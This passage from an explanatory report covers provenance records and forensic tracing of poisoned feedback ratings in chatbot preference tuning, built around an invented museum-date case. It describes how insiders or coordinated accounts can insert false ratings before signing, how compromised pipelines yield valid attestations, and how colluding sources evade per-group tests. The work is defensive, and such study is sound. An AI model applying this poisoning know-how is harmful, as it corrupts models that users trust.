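The saved file would still show 1%. Changes in real training can be much larger, as with Meta's hundredfold increase in the share of loved answers.

Chaudhuri and colleagues write that developers often clean, copy or extend a dataset without giving it a new version number, and that some training software lets them add data during a run. Novak and colleagues give the example of a researcher with several copies of an economics dataset, filtered by year, country or region. A record that names only "the economics dataset" doesn't show which copy it refers to.

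Chaudhuri and colleagues recommend saving the result of each transformation as a separate dataset with its own provenance record and a link to the original. *AI Data Security* similarly recommends that developers store an individual item as a new entry whenever they make a lasting change to it. For the museum ratings, this would mean keeping one version from before deduplication, one from after, and the program that turned the first into the second. The weights can be a column in the final version.

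Some changes happen too late to appear in a saved dataset. According to Novak and colleagues, Google can check each item during processing and leave out any that its policies don't allow in training. The batch then lists the ratings that a run was allowed to use, and only a log from the filter can show which ones it used. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) makes the same distinction. Its provenance records establish which datasets were eligible, and a separate mathematical proof establishes which batches the run used.

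The lineage can also break after training. If an engineer copies Chat-13 to another folder without its record, and a colleague trains Chat-14 from the copy, a search that starts from the museum ratings will find Chat-13 but miss Chat-14. Novak and colleagues therefore want model storage to keep a link from each model to its predecessors.

### Freezing a log that keeps growing

A chatbot's feedback log grows continuously as users submit ratings. Chaudhuri and colleagues note that provenance tools work well for data that a company imports at intervals and stores in fixed versions, but that continuously growing logs, such as search logs, may need a more specialised approach.

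Suppose a training run's record describes its data only as "all ratings from March". On April 1, a search for those ratings returns 20,000. By June, the same search returns 19,600 because some users have deleted conversations, and other users have changed a thumbs-up to a thumbs-down. Investigators who ran the search in June would examine different ratings from the ones the model learned from.

The developer can close each batch of ratings at a fixed time, apply filters with known version numbers, save the remaining ratings and weights, and give the result a permanent ID. A rating that arrives late goes into the next batch. If someone finds an error, the corrected batch gets a new version number, and the old version keeps its links to the models trained on it.

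Fast training cycles require automated record-keeping. At its published pace, Cursor could go through 12 to 16 batches a day, too many for engineers to document by hand. For continuous data in general, *Attestream* (2026) proposes records that link each delivery of data to the one before it, to the models that used it, and to the models later retrained from those. This last link matters for the museum attack because every checkpoint in a fast feedback loop starts from the previous one, so one bad batch in the morning can affect all the models released that day.

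### Naming the batch or listing every rating

Chaudhuri and colleagues leave open how much detail a record should contain. It could give only the dataset's name, or it could cover every example, which takes more storage and work but lets someone check whether a particular example was in the training data. They also mention options in between.

If the record gave only the batch's name, investigators could find every model trained on Batch 58 but couldn't tell whether the batch contained rating R-20417, so they would have to treat all those models as suspect. A complete list of the ratings in each batch would let them rule models out. If none of the 200 false ratings appears in the batches used to train Chat-11 or the models it descends from, the museum attack can't explain Chat-11's wrong answer.

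Novak and colleagues consider dataset-level records enough for pretraining, where fewer researchers work with fewer and larger datasets. They recommend metadata for each row in fine-tuning, where researchers mix examples from many sources. Preference tuning is like fine-tuning in this respect, since a batch combines ratings from thousands of people who have little in common.

These records take little storage. In Abdullah X's three main experiments, the log and the ordered list of IDs took about 50 to 200 bytes per training example. At that rate, the records for a million ratings would need 50 to 200 megabytes, compared with 11 gigabytes for one saved checkpoint of his 2.8-billion-parameter model. He worked with ordinary text, and the estimate leaves out the conversations, which the developer has to store anyway to train on them.

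A developer can reduce storage further by saving the list of ratings once, with the frozen batch. Each training run that uses the whole batch then needs to record only the batch's ID and version, which investigators can use to look up the full list.

Collecting these records after an attack would take much more work. Novak and colleagues warn that lineage is hard to collect afterwards, and they advise companies to record fine detail during training, even if they don't yet need it.

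### Three ways to capture the records

Chaudhuri and colleagues describe three ways to collect provenance, each with different gaps. The simplest is to build logging into the libraries that load data and save checkpoints. When the training program opens Batch 58, the library writes the batch's ID to the run record. This clearly links the batch to the run, but only for programs that use the library. If an engineer loads the ratings with a separate script, those ratings won't appear in the run record.

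The second method is to mine the logs that storage systems already keep of every file they read or write. These logs also cover the engineer's script. However, they may show only that job 8841 opened a certain file, so someone has to work out that the job trained Chat-13 and that the file contained Batch 58. The logs may also suggest false connections, since Novak and colleagues found that automatic collection can connect too many things when many teams share a system. For example, if a shared job reads the museum ratings for one team and recipe data for another, the ratings could appear to be linked to a cooking model.

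Chaudhuri and colleagues consider the third method ideal. Each job declares its inputs and outputs in advance and runs in a sandbox, a restricted environment that blocks access to anything else and records what the job reads and writes. An undeclared file of ratings could not enter training unnoticed. But everyone in the organisation would have to run their jobs this way, and Chaudhuri and colleagues expect full sandboxing of training to be difficult and costly.

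The declaration is much less reliable without the sandbox. *Reusing Assurance Evidence in AI Pipelines* (2026) notes that in ordinary software, programmers' lists of the files a program depends on are often wrong. Researchers found such errors in 31 open-source projects. The tool Rattle avoids the problem by observing which files a program actually uses.

Google combined several of these methods in the system that Novak and colleagues describe. Automatic sensors record which job read, wrote or deleted which data. Programs add information the sensors can't detect, such as the fact that they anonymised a dataset. Google also checks a job's declared inputs and outputs against its policies before the job starts.

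For a developer that trains on ratings, the same combination of file logs and records kept by the programs themselves seems the most practical. File logs show that a deduplication program read one file and wrote another, but not that it dropped 39 of 40 ratings about the museum. The program itself has to record which ratings it removed and why. The file logs can then show whether any other program changed the batch.

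### Privacy, retention and deletion

The fields that help most in an investigation are also the most sensitive. The account code shows whether fifty ratings came from one person, but it also links everything that person rated. The prompt may contain medical or financial details that would identify the user even without the account code.

Anthropic prioritises privacy when it stores feedback. It unlinks feedback from the user's ID and does not combine it with the user's other conversations. Its policy doesn't specify whether a pseudonym replaces the ID. If none does, investigators can't group suspicious ratings by account.

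As a compromise, the developer can record a pseudonym for each account, computed from the account's ID with a secret key that a small security team could hold. An account keeps the same pseudonym until the key changes, and people without the key can't work out whose it is. Changing the key every three months would prevent anyone without the old keys from following a user for years. Investigators could still see that one account submitted fifty ratings in March, but not that it returned in July.

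The provenance records need protection too. Novak and colleagues generally favour making metadata widely readable inside a company so that researchers can find useful data, but they recognise that detailed metadata can be sensitive. Access to records of individual ratings should be restricted, and most engineers would need only the batch's ID and a summary.

Google and Anthropic limit how long they keep feedback, but a model can pass on what it learned to successors that remain in use after the ratings are gone. *AI Data Security* recommends a record of data changes whose entries nobody can alter or delete, but acknowledges that developers may need to delete old material from it. A developer can reduce this conflict by keeping conversations in an ordinary database and putting only rating IDs and batch numbers in the permanent record.

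Abdullah X used a similar arrangement. When he deleted an example's content, he kept its ID in the training record to mark the example's place. He warns that keeping the ID may conflict with a deletion policy if the ID reveals who the person was, and suggests keyed pseudonyms for this reason too. He cites the right to erasure in Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, but doesn't claim that his method satisfies it.

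Erasure requires some link between users and their ratings. *The ShareLM Collection and Plugin* (2024) describes a project in which people donate their chatbot conversations and must supply their user ID to have published ones removed. A company that has permanently cut the link between users and ratings may be unable to find the ratings a user wants deleted. The same applies when users withdraw permission for training. Novak and colleagues suggest storing an identifier for the user and checking that user's current preference before each use of the data, which works only while the identifier remains.

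How much an investigator can still trace depends on what the developer deleted:

| Deleted | What investigators can still find | What they lose |
|---|---|---|
| Link to the account, including any pseudonym | The conversation, its batch and the models it reached | Whether many ratings came from one account |
| Conversation text | Account code, time, batch and models | Whether the rating concerned the museum |
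| Whole rating record, but not its ID in the batch list | That a rating with this ID reached certain models | Who gave it, when, and what it rewarded |
| Rating record and its ID in the batch list | Which models used the batch | Any sign that this rating was in it |

The second row is the biggest problem in the museum case, because investigators would normally start by searching for conversations about the museum. The developer could keep a short subject label, such as "museum opening dates", after deleting the text. A label that broad reveals little about most users, but a label that names a rare illness or a small employer could identify someone.

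Deleting a rating doesn't undo its effect on models that have already learned from it. If the attacker asks for erasure after Chat-13 comes out, the chatbot can keep giving the wrong year even though the developer has deleted the conversation that would have explained the error.

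## How records are protected and tied to a model

An investigator who traces the museum ratings to Chat-13 must rely on records that someone may have edited. An employee who added false ratings to Batch 58 could also change the run record to name Batch 57 instead. Developers can make such changes detectable with cryptographic hashes, digital signatures and attestations, which software companies already use to protect their programs.

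### Hashes, signatures and attestations

A *cryptographic hash* is a short code that a fixed procedure computes from a file. The SHA-256 procedure returns 32 bytes, whether the file contains one rating or an entire model. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing a single thumbs-up to a thumbs-down gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to construct two different files with the same SHA-256 hash. If the run record contains the hash of Batch 58, investigators can hash the stored file again and compare the results. A match shows that they have the ratings the record refers to.

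A hash alone doesn't protect against someone who can edit both a batch of feedback and its record, because that person could change the ratings, compute the new hash and overwrite the old one. A *digital signature* prevents this. The signer keeps a private key secret and publishes a matching public key. Signing software uses the private key and the hash to produce a signature, which anyone can check with the public key. Without the private key, the editor can't produce a valid signature for the altered batch. People who check a signature also need to know whose key it is, so a trusted authority issues a certificate linking the public key to a person or system.

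An *attestation* is a signed statement about how a dataset or model was made. It includes the hash of the file it describes, so nobody can pass it off as a statement about another file. For example, a training service could sign a statement that it produced a particular checkpoint from a particular batch, giving the hash of each.

### One hash for 50,000 ratings

With a *Merkle tree*, the developer can prove that one rating belongs to the batch without revealing the others. If the developer instead hashed the whole batch file, checking that hash would require the whole file, including thousands of users' private conversations.

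A batch of four ratings shows how this works. The developer hashes each rating to get $h_1$ to $h_4$, then joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair:

$$h_{12} = H(h_1 \,\|\, h_2), \qquad h_{34} = H(h_3 \,\|\, h_4), \qquad \text{root} = H(h_{12} \,\|\, h_{34})$$

Here $H$ is the hash procedure and $\|$ joins two hashes end to end. Changing any of the four ratings changes the root. To prove that rating 3 is in the batch, the developer reveals rating 3, $h_4$ and $h_{12}$. An auditor can compute $h_3$, then $h_{34}$, then the root, and compare the result with the root the developer signed.

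Suppose Batch 58 contains 50,000 ratings. Each round of pairing halves the number of hashes, from 50,000 to 25,000 to 12,500 and so on, until one remains after 16 rounds. The proof needs one neighbouring hash from each round, so its size is about

$$16 \times 32 = 512 \text{ bytes}.$$

A plain list of all 50,000 hashes would take 1.6 megabytes. The proof also grows very slowly with batch size. For a million ratings, it needs 20 hashes, or 640 bytes.

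A hash doesn't fully hide a short record. Someone who guessed an account code, a question and a thumbs-up could hash the guess and see whether the result matched the record's hash. The developer can prevent this by adding a long random number to each record before hashing it, and keeping that number secret until it reveals the rating.

Proving that a rating is absent takes more work, because showing where some ratings are doesn't rule out another one elsewhere in the tree. The developer can make such a proof possible by sorting the ratings by ID before building the tree. If R-31249 and R-31251 are then in neighbouring positions, R-31250 can't be in the batch. The proof needs both neighbours' paths, which take at most 32 hashes, or about one kilobyte. It also needs evidence that the developer sorted the ratings, for example from an auditor who has checked the complete list of IDs once.

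A proof of absence shows only that one ID is missing from one batch. The same rating could have entered that batch under another ID, or reached the model through another batch. To show that rating R-31250 never influenced the model Chat-13, the developer needs a complete signed list of the batches used to train Chat-13, its reward model and the models it descends from, with a proof of absence for each batch.

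Investigators inside the company who have access to the full lists can search them. The short proofs are mainly useful for outside auditors and for users who want to know whether a company trained on their feedback.

### From a frozen batch to a signed model

For the museum ratings, the developer could build the chain as follows:

1. The data service freezes Batch 58 and writes every rating in the same layout, since even an extra space would change a hash. Each record includes the rating's weight.
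2. The service builds the Merkle tree and puts the root in a *manifest*, a short file that also gives the batch's ID, its version, the number of ratings and the versions of the filters. It then signs the manifest.
3. Before training, the training service checks the signature and computes the root again from the ratings it has loaded. If the roots differ, the run stops.
4. The training service records the settings and the hashes of the starting model, the reward model and the training program.
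5. When training ends, the service hashes the new checkpoint and signs an attestation that links this hash to all the inputs.
6. The release system accepts only checkpoints with a valid attestation.

The check in step 3 takes little compute. If the average conversation is ten kilobytes, the batch is 500 megabytes, which an ordinary processor can hash in seconds.

If the developer uses PPO, they first train the reward model, Reward-9, on the ratings, so Reward-9 needs its own attestation. Chat-13's attestation includes the hash of Reward-9's attestation. An auditor can start with the Chat-13 file, follow these hashes back to a batch, and use a 512-byte proof to confirm that the batch contains a particular museum rating.

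### VAMP and Atlas

Microsoft researchers Stokes, England and Kane described most of this chain in *Preventing Machine Learning Poisoning Attacks Using Authentication and Provenance* (2021). They adapted a system for authenticating images, video and audio to protect datasets, training software and models as well. In their version, VAMP, each of these has a signed manifest containing its hashes. A model's manifest can point to the manifests of its training data and of any earlier model it started from.

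VAMP can hash a dataset as a whole, in equal pieces, or in minibatches, the small groups of examples that a model learns from at each step. Hashing by minibatch lets the training program check data throughout a run, but each minibatch size needs its own set of hashes. A Merkle tree with one hash per rating would avoid this, because the program could check any grouping of the ratings.

Unlike statistical filters, hash checks reliably detect changes to a dataset, but only those made after its creator signed it. The museum attacker's thumbs-up enters the batch before the signing, so VAMP would authenticate it along with the honest ratings. The design also assumes that VAMP's own computers are secure, and the paper does not measure how much the checks slow down training.

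Intel researchers later proposed *Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025), a system for cases where the company running the training may be dishonest. *Atlas* hashes everything that enters or leaves each stage of a model's development. The training program runs in a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor that isolates a program from the rest of the machine and can prove which software is running. A key created in that environment signs an attestation, which includes the hashes of the attestations for all verified inputs.

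Atlas stores the attestations in a log built as a Merkle tree, and the operator can only add entries to it. A verifier first checks the signatures and compares the file's hash with the expected one. It then checks the hardware's evidence that the right program ran, and follows the chain back as far as its own policy requires.

This design could expose the dishonest platforms that Entezami and Naseh described, which alter a customer's ratings before tuning a model on them. The customer could compute the batch's root before handing over the ratings and compare it with the root in the attestation. An ordinary signature wouldn't be enough, because the platform could sign the customer's root and still train on altered ratings. To do that with Atlas, the platform would also have to defeat the hardware's check on the program.

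In preliminary tests, Atlas added less than 8% overhead to training. If that figure held for Cursor's fastest schedule, it would add at most 24 minutes to a five-hour cycle. Storing the results of earlier checks cut verification time by up to half. Spoczynski and colleagues tested the system by fine-tuning the text-analysis model BERT and a model that ranks search results. Neither test involved preference tuning or a large chat model. The researchers list training across many machines as future work and say that supporting GPUs, the processors that do most AI training, is still a problem. They also cite a project that ran models such as Llama 2 in protected hardware with less than 10% overhead, which suggests that overhead could stay modest for somewhat larger models.

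### What the common formats can express

Many developers already log their training runs with tools such as Weights & Biases. Spoczynski and colleagues note that these tools typically produce unauthenticated records, which outsiders have little reason to trust. Five established formats cover parts of the problem, but all were designed for software packages, datasets or models rather than individual ratings.

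| Format | Main purpose | What it can express about training data |
|---|---|---|
| SLSA 1.2 | Show how a platform produced a file | The batch's name and hash, as an input to the run |
| in-toto | Check who carried out each production step, and in what order | Signed claims about the batch, including custom ones |
| OpenSSF model signing | Show that nobody has changed a model since its signing | Training-data sources are a planned addition |
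| SPDX | List a product's components and their relationships | A description of each dataset and a link to the model trained on it |
| CycloneDX | List a product's components | The datasets named in a model's description |

Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA) is a set of industry guidelines against tampering. The current version, announced in November 2025 (SLSA, 2025), added requirements for managing source code to the existing ones for building software, but SLSA has no equivalent requirements for training data. A developer can still treat a training run as a build and list the batch as an input.

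SPDX and CycloneDX are formats for a *bill of materials*, a list of everything that went into a product. A list for Chat-13 could include Batch 58, but that wouldn't prove the training run used the batch. SLSA compares a bill of materials to the ingredient label on food, and its own guidelines to the safety rules that make the label credible. A developer would therefore need both a list and an attestation.

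None of the five formats appears to have a dedicated field for a single rating or for the person who gave it. The easiest way to add them is with in-toto, because it lets developers define new types of statement. A statement for a batch of ratings would need the Merkle root, the number of ratings, the layout of each record and the hashes of the filter programs. The account pseudonym, judgement and weight would be in the individual records, so developers could publish the statement without exposing them. Developers would also have to agree on a definition of the statement, or every auditor would need separate software for each company.

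*The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* goes further, arguing that neither SLSA nor in-toto can represent the lineage of AI models, because a model can have several parents from different organisations and the same training procedure can produce different results. Having several parents shouldn't be an obstacle, since a SLSA record can list several inputs. A bigger problem is that SLSA rates each product separately from its inputs. Chat-13 could reach the highest level even if Reward-9 had no provenance record, so an auditor would have to check the whole chain.

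### What industry and government guidance asks for

The most detailed requirements for training data come from *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain* (2025), by the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry project hosted by the standards organisation OASIS. It asks developers to keep a manifest of their data sources, including those used for fine-tuning, with exact versions, origins, hashes, statistics and every processing step. It also asks them to cryptographically protect the weights given to different sources, because someone could change a model's behaviour by altering these weights while leaving the data untouched. For example, an employee could quadruple the weight of the museum ratings.

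The coalition wants developers to sign checkpoints and verify them before each further stage of training. It describes an insider who alters a recently saved checkpoint and then forces the run to restart from it. The feedback batch would still pass every check, so the provenance chain has to cover intermediate checkpoints as well as the final model.

The NSA and its partner agencies ask developers to digitally sign the original data and have each person who revises it sign the new version. They recommend signature methods that future quantum computers couldn't break. Developers should also check the training database's certificate before a run. If the check fails, they should stop the run and audit the whole database for changes. Programs make most of the revisions to ratings, so the deduplication service would need its own signing key.

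In March 2026, the Australian Cyber Security Centre revised its guidance with agencies from Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. The centre's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026) lists the changes, which include new advice on isolating and testing data before use and on testing whether models behave as expected. In the full guidance, which New Zealand's NCSC-NZ also published, the agencies ask organisations to keep an AI bill of materials and a registry of verified, tested and approved model versions. They warn that tests against reference data are worthless if someone has poisoned that data too.

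The Coalition for Secure AI calls provenance one of the most effective defences against data poisoning. The 2026 guidance is more careful about hashes and signatures, warning that they verify data only against its source and miss any changes made before publication. But the agencies expect a full history of changes to let organisations identify poisoned data early. That is plausible when someone alters a stored dataset, because the history would contain an unexplained change, but not when a rating was false from the start.

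### Valid signatures on false data

A valid signature shows that a record hasn't changed since signing, but it doesn't show that the rating was honest or that the record was accurate when signed. If a software bug stores every thumbs-down as a thumbs-up, the data service will sign the reversed ratings, and every later signature check will succeed.

An insider can exploit the same gap. An engineer who can write to the feedback log could add 200 museum ratings just before the data service freezes the batch. The ratings would then be part of the Merkle tree, and the developer could prove with 512 bytes that each of them belonged to the batch.

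Attackers can also take over the system that signs records. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* gives the example of LiteLLM, an open-source library for working with language models. In early 2026, attackers compromised its release pipeline and published a version that stole passwords and other credentials. According to the paper, a compromised pipeline can issue valid signatures for malicious software because the legitimate system did produce it. An attacker who controlled a training cluster could get a valid attestation for a poisoned model in the same way.

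With ordinary software, an independent team can often expose such an attack by rebuilding the program and comparing hashes. This rarely works for large models because small differences in rounding and in the order of calculations build up during training, so two runs usually produce different weights even without tampering. As an exception, Abdullah X repeated runs exactly on single processors.

### Making false records harder to create

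Auditors can still repeat the steps before training. The same paper recommends separating training from the parts of a pipeline that always give the same result. Filtering and deduplication can be among those parts if the developer records the program versions and random seeds. An auditor could rerun the filters on the frozen log and compare the new root with the signed one. Any rating inserted between the log and the batch would make the two roots differ. However, the developer has to keep the unfiltered log, including conversations it might otherwise delete.

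This check misses ratings added to the log itself. To detect those, the developer could have a separate team run a record-keeping service with its own signing key. When a user clicks, the product would send the rating to the feedback log and its hash to the service. Every minute, the service would build a Merkle tree from the new hashes and sign the root. If an engineer added 200 ratings in March and dated them to February, they couldn't add the ratings' hashes to roots that the service had already signed. An audit of the batch would find 200 ratings without a valid proof of inclusion in a February root.

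The hashes would take up little storage even for a very busy product. If Cursor's Tab model handles 400 million requests a day, storing one 32-byte hash for each would take 12.8 gigabytes a day. Reliability would be harder to achieve. If the service went down for an hour, honest ratings from that hour would look the same as forged ones. The developer would have to discard them or accept ratings without proofs, an exception that an insider could exploit.

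The record-keeping team could also dishonestly replace its own old entries. An *append-only log* lets others detect this. New entries go at the end of a Merkle tree, and the operator can prove that today's tree contains yesterday's unchanged. If an outside auditor keeps a copy of yesterday's root, the operator can't replace or remove an entry from yesterday's tree without failing that proof. Auditors also need to compare their copies, since the operator could show different logs to different people.

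Stokes and colleagues also point out that such a log preserves the order of entries without relying on the signer's clock. If someone stole the data service's key in April, they could sign a false batch and date it to March, but they couldn't place it among the March entries. Investigators could therefore still trust the batches logged before the theft. However, mistakes also stay in the log permanently, which is another reason to keep conversations out of it.

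Requiring two people to approve changes makes it harder for one insider to corrupt the software that creates the records. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends this for the code that defines a model, and a developer could apply the same rule to filters and logging software. SLSA cites the case of a contractor at SushiSwap, a cryptocurrency exchange, who changed its code to redirect money to himself, and suggests that a second reviewer could have caught the change. Reviews take time, but the developer needs them only when the software changes, so batches can still go through automatically, even on a five-hour schedule.

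All these measures take effect once the product registers a click. An insider who creates fake accounts and rates answers through the normal interface gets a valid entry in every log. A bug in the interface can also send the same wrong rating to both the feedback log and the record-keeping service. Developers can look for such bugs by having testers press known buttons each day and checking which ratings arrive in the batch.

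## Tracing a false answer back to the ratings behind it

Investigators can use protected records to establish that a batch of ratings went into a model, but not which of those ratings led it to learn a false answer. They have to narrow the list and then test whether the ratings they suspect were responsible. The case used throughout this section is invented, including its counts and test results.

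A developer uses KTO to train three chat models in turn, directly from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. M1 learns from batch B1. M2 starts from M1 and learns from batch B2, and M3 starts from M2 and learns from batch B3. While M3 is in use, a museum that opened in 1962 complains that the chatbot gives its opening year as 1926.

### Finding the batch to search first

The investigators ask each model 1,000 times when the museum opened, using 20 different wordings. They turn off web search so that the models can't copy the year from a web page. M1 never answers 1926, M2 does 110 times, and M3 does 140 times.

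A few questions per model would not have been enough. M2 gives the wrong year in 11% of its answers, so the chance of missing it in ten attempts is

$$0.89^{10} \approx 31\%.$$

A thousand correct answers from M1 make it unlikely that M1 gives the wrong year more than about 0.3% of the time, but they don't prove that it never does.

Since the false year first appears in M2, the investigators start by searching B2. They also compare the records of the two training runs. If the developer added encyclopedia articles between M1 and M2, for instance, the error could have come from those.

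B1 could still have contributed. It might have raised the chance of the wrong year from one in a million to one in 2,000, and the model would probably still answer 1,000 questions without making that mistake. Investigators who have the models' weights can check more precisely by calculating the probability each model assigns to a sentence containing the wrong year. This reveals changes far too small to find by asking questions.

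### From 50,000 ratings to a list of suspects

B2 contains 50,000 ratings. The investigators search it for every conversation about the museum's opening, whichever year the answer gave. Searching only for "1926" would miss thumbs-down ratings on answers that gave the correct year, which also push the model towards the wrong one.

The investigators find 620 ratings that concern the claim. Just 14 accounts gave 540 of them. They then look up everything else those accounts rated and find 900 ratings in B2 and 300 in B3.

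| How the investigators search B2 | Ratings under suspicion | Share of B2 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| By text | 620 | 1.2% | Misses 360 other ratings from the 14 accounts |
| By account | 900 | 1.8% | Leaves out 80 ratings of the claim from other accounts |
| With no account field | 50,000 | 100% | Cannot clear any rating |

In the last row, the account field is missing. A text search would still find the 620 ratings, but the investigators wouldn't know that 14 accounts gave most of them, and any of the other 49,380 ratings could have come from the same people. To be certain of removing everything those people contributed, the developer would have to discard the whole batch.

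The 360 ratings on other subjects could come from ordinary use, or the attacker could have added them to make the accounts look normal. They could also promote a second false claim that nobody has noticed. The 80 ratings from other accounts probably include some from honest visitors, but some may come from accounts the attacker used only once or twice. A cautious investigator could set aside both groups and the 540 for review, a total of 980 ratings.

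### Retraining without the suspect ratings

It is suspicious that so few accounts rated the same obscure fact so often, but this doesn't prove that their ratings changed M2. To find out whether they did, the investigators train M1 on B2 again with the original settings but without the 900 ratings. They then ask the new model the same 1,000 questions.

Removing any 900 ratings could change the model, so as a control they train another version without 900 ratings chosen at random. Suspect ratings make up 1.8% of the batch, so the random set includes about 16 of them on average. They also retrain on the full batch, and train each version three times with different random seeds to see how much the results vary by chance.

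| Ratings used to retrain M1 | Wrong answers per 1,000 in three runs | Average |
|---|---|---|
| All of B2 | 104, 117, 109 | 110 |
| B2 without 900 random ratings | 112, 101, 114 | 109 |
| B2 without the 900 suspect ratings | 3, 7, 2 | 4 |

Sampling alone typically moves a count of about 110 up or down by ten. The drop to 4 is far larger than that, and the random removal had no visible effect, so the suspect ratings were the main cause of the false answer in M2. If the average had dropped only to 60, the investigators would have looked next at the 80 ratings from other accounts. If it hadn't dropped at all, they would have had no evidence that the 14 accounts caused the error.

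A stricter control would remove about 900 ratings from other accounts that were just as active. Frequent users may ask different questions from occasional ones, so removing ratings from any group of frequent users could affect the model more than removing a random sample of ratings.

The test can show which ratings caused the false answer, but not why the raters gave them. Fourteen volunteers who all trusted the same misprinted guidebook could have produced the same figures. To judge intent, the investigators would have to look at how the raters used their accounts, for example whether they asked one question repeatedly until the wrong year came up.

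The investigators test M3 separately because it could have inherited the error from M2 or learned it again from B3. They start from the retrained M2 that rarely gives the wrong year and train it on B3 twice, once with the 300 ratings from the 14 accounts and once without them. If the error stays rare in both versions, M3 probably inherited it. If the error returns only when the 300 ratings are included, those ratings alone could have caused M3 to relearn it. If it returns in both versions, something else in B3 also supports it.

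The comparison in the table takes nine training runs, which would be expensive for a large commercial model. A developer that uses a separate reward model could first retrain only that model without the suspect ratings, which is cheaper. If the retrained reward model still scores the wrong year above the right one, removing those ratings alone is unlikely to correct the chat model.

All these tests require the developer to have kept M1, the settings and the frozen contents of B2.

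### Following the batch forward

The investigators next have to find everything else that learned from B2. Chaudhuri and colleagues write that after an attack on a training platform, provenance can quickly identify the models that need analysis and retraining. Investigators can use the same kind of search to find the models affected by a poisoned batch.

They first list every job that read B2, along with the models and datasets those jobs produced. They then look for jobs that read any of those products, and continue until a search finds nothing new. In the invented case, the list looks like this:

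| Model or dataset | How B2 reached it | What a test finds |
|---|---|---|
| M2 | Learned from B2 | 110 wrong answers in 1,000 |
| M3 | Started from M2 | 140 wrong answers in 1,000 |
| M2-compact | The same model with its weights stored less precisely | 108 wrong answers in 1,000 |
| M2-phone | A smaller model that learned to imitate M2 | 60 wrong answers in 1,000 |
| Reward model R2 | Another team trained it on B2 | Scores 1926 above 1962 |
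| Dataset D1 | M2 wrote its 200,000 example answers | 31 examples contain the wrong year |
| Travel assistant T1 | Learned from D1 | No wrong answers in 1,000 |

M2-compact is a *quantised* copy of M2 that needs less memory and computing power. Chaudhuri and colleagues treat a quantised model as a new product that needs its own provenance record. They also want records for every model that a developer combines into a larger one. Without such records, the developer could withdraw M2 and leave the compact copy running on millions of devices.

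M2-phone is a *distilled* model, a small model that a developer trains on a larger one's output. Neither M2-phone nor T1 used user ratings directly. Searching D1 for the 14 accounts would find nothing, because M2 wrote every example in it. Only the record that M2 produced D1 connects the dataset to the attack.

As T1 shows, a link to B2 doesn't prove that a model learned the false claim, so the search gives investigators a list of models to test. They also need to search forward from B3, which contains 300 ratings from the same accounts and may have reached models that B2 did not.

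This case was unusually easy because the account records pointed to 14 suspects. If the suspicious ratings had come from hundreds of accounts, or if much of the text had been missing, the investigators would have needed other ways to narrow the search.

### Removing one group at a time

*Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learning Models* (Baracaldo, Chen and colleagues, 2017) proposes testing data in groups that share a source. The IBM researchers designed the method to filter data before a model's release, but investigators can also use it afterwards. Its steps are simple:

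1. Choose a field from the provenance records, such as the account or device that supplied each example.
2. Divide the data into groups with the same value in that field.
3. Train one model with a group and one without it.
4. Compare the two on test data from a trusted source, and discard the group if the model does better without it.

The method also works without trusted data, but the source being examined could then influence its own test. To prevent this, Baracaldo and colleagues use half of each source's data for training and half for testing, and leave out both halves when they examine that source.

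A small simulation with 200 honest data points and 30 poisoned ones demonstrates the problem. Removing the poisoned points only from the training half lowered the model's measured accuracy from 82% to 78%, because the model's correct answers still counted as errors on the poisoned points in the test half. Removing those points as well raised the accuracy to 93%, which exposed the source of the problem.

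The main tests used small classifiers and simulated sensors. In one test, two of the 12 devices supplied 200 poisoned examples out of 1,000, which reduced accuracy by about 20 percentage points. The method needed at least 120 trusted examples to do better than no defence. With 280, it restored almost all of the lost accuracy.

The method can also remove honest groups and leave the model less accurate. In a test with 50 examples per device and 10% of the devices compromised, accuracy was 85.8% without the defence and 83.4% with it.

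Baracaldo and colleagues assume that the attacker wants to lower a model's overall accuracy, which one wrong date barely affects. The method would suit the museum case better if the investigators compared how often each model answers 1926 instead of comparing overall accuracy.

The investigators also need to limit the number of groups, because the method requires one retraining run per group. If 12,000 accounts contributed to B2, testing each would take 12,000 runs. The investigators could test only the accounts that rated the claim, which would take at most 94 runs, for the 14 main suspects and up to 80 others. Or they could group all the accounts by sign-up week, which might take about 50 runs and could reveal accounts that someone created together.

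Testing one account at a time can fail when several work together. Removing one of the 14 accounts removes about 39 ratings and leaves the other 501. The wrong answers might drop from 110 to 104 per 1,000, a change small enough to be due to chance. Each account would look harmless even though together they caused the error. Baracaldo and colleagues assume that sources act independently and leave collusion to future work.

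### Clustering examples by their effect

Investigators can also use the model to help form the groups. In *Poison Forensics*, Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues (2022) start with one known mistake and repeatedly discard training examples that did not contribute to it. They tested this on classifiers that recognise images or malicious software.

For each training example, the method calculates how the model's final layer would change if the model had learned nothing from that example. It then clusters examples with similar effects, dividing the whole training set into two clusters in the first round. Next, it makes the model unlearn one cluster by training it to treat every label as equally likely for those examples, while keeping its answers on the rest. This takes much less computation than training a new model.

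Let $F$ be the original model and $F^-$ the model after unlearning. For the known mistake, the researchers calculate the loss $\ell = -\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives to the wrong answer. They discard the cluster as innocent if

$$\ell(F) \ge \ell(F^-),$$

which means that the model is at least as confident in the mistake without those examples. They divide the remaining data again and stop when they can't discard any more.

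In one image test, the original loss averaged 0.09, a probability of about 91% for the wrong answer. Unlearning an innocent cluster lowered the loss to 0.02, a probability of about 98%, because the poisoned examples then made up a larger share of the data. Unlearning a poisoned cluster raised the loss to 6.91, a probability of about 0.1%. The gap was wide enough for the method to tell easily which cluster to keep.

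Across nine combinations of attack and dataset, Shan and colleagues identified at least 96.8% of the poisoned examples, and at least 98.4% of the examples they identified were poisoned. On a training set of 50,000 images, the same number of items as in B2, tracing one attack took about 11 minutes on a single-GPU computer. The largest set, with 2.6 million images, took about three and a half hours.

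The researchers also tested attackers who knew about the method and tried to disguise their data. In a face-recognition test, the best working disguise reduced the method's share of correct identifications only to 95.9%. It also cut the attack's success rate from 99.5% to 28.3%, because data that resemble honest examples are less effective at teaching the model something false.

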